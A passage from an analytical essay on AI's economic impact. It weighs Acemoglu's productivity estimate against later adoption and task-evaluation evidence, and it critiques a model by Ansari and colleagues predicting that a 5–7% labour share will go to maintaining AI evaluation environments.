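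The estimate depends heavily on its inputs, which described the technology of about 2023. Acemoglu took the share of tasks AI could affect from the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, the share of those worth automating from an early study of computer vision, and the cost savings from experiments with the chatbots of the time. If the share of tasks automated and the average saving were both twice as large, the predicted gain would be four times as large, about 2.6%.

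Later evidence suggests that AI's abilities have spread more widely than a sharp division between easy and hard tasks would imply. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks. It found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But the study covered only text-based tasks that language models could attempt, which leaves out much of the work that is hardest to automate. Evaluating the finished text also can't fully settle the cases Acemoglu called hard, because even experienced people may not know whether the answer is right.

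Businesses have also adopted AI widely. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of businesses reported using AI (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). A firm counts as a user whether AI does half its work or drafts an occasional email, so the figure doesn't show what share of tasks AI has changed.

The effect on the whole economy is harder to find. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the newsletter writer aleximas explains why gains in experiments may not appear in national statistics. Researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to use it well, while ordinary workers may not use it, or may use it poorly. Savings on some tasks may also add little to total output if other tasks become bottlenecks. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) cites two contrasting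 studies. In one, an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve about 15% more problems per hour. In the other, Danish records showed almost no effect on earnings or hours in the first two years of adoption, and ruled out changes of more than about 2%.

The Danish study measured what happened to workers, not productivity, and was published in 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest systems. The decade covered by Acemoglu's estimates also has years left. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports that economists remain divided and that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford expects AI to make massive productivity gains possible. Acemoglu's figures now look low as estimates of what AI could do, but the evidence so far doesn't show that he was wrong about how much the economy would gain.

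### Will people always have to evaluate?

The break-even calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the environment up to date. When tax rules change, for example, a payroll environment with an old answer key rewards wrong totals. If the insurer had to spend 15% of its original $500,000 on updates each year, or $75,000, it would need 7,500 claims a year, at a saving of $10 each, to cover them.

Ansari and colleagues argue that such upkeep will provide lasting work for people, who will write rubrics, audit results, deal with exceptions and update standards. In their model this work builds a stock of AI capability, part of which becomes obsolete each year. A company may replace its software, customers may start asking for different things, or managers may change their minds about what counts as good work. In the long run, the share of labour that goes into this work is

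γδ ÷ (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here δ is the fraction of capability that becomes obsolete each year, γ is how strongly capability raises productivity, α is capital's share of income, and r is the interest rate. The share is 5.7% when δ is 0.15, γ is 0.05, α is 0.35 and r is 0.04. Ansari and colleagues drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered plausible. The average share was 5.85%, and they summarise the likely share as 5–7%, although the middle 80% of results ran from about 3.1% to 8.5%.

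The results depend on the ranges they chose, so even a large number of draws doesn't make this a measurement. They call the ranges conservative, but there is no direct estimate of γ or δ from economic data yet. The formula is also more sensitive to γ than it first appears. With γ at 0.05, even very rapid obsolescence can't raise the share much above 7%, so a high forecast requires AI capability both to have a large effect on productivity and to become obsolete quickly.

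The claim that demand will never disappear follows almost directly from assuming that capability wears out and that only human work can restore it. The first assumption is reasonable for most jobs. For tasks that stay the same, Farboodi and colleagues assume the opposite, that data never loses its value. They too expect people to have an advantage at new tasks until machines have enough data to take over.

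The second assumption is more doubtful. If a tax authority publishes new rates, an AI system could read them, update the answer key and test the result. People would be harder to replace when an organisation changes its aims, because somebody has to decide the new standard. But that decision may take little labour. A manager can change a refund policy in an afternoon, and the change can apply to millions of refunds.

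The people who wrote the paper probably also have a commercial interest in its conclusion. It lists no affiliations, but it mentions "our platform data" on contracts and hourly rates, which suggests that at least some of them are connected with a business that supplies this kind of work. Rising spending on environments and expert graders shows that demand is strong now, but not whether it will last. Companies would also spend heavily on human evaluation if they were using it to build the systems that will replace it.
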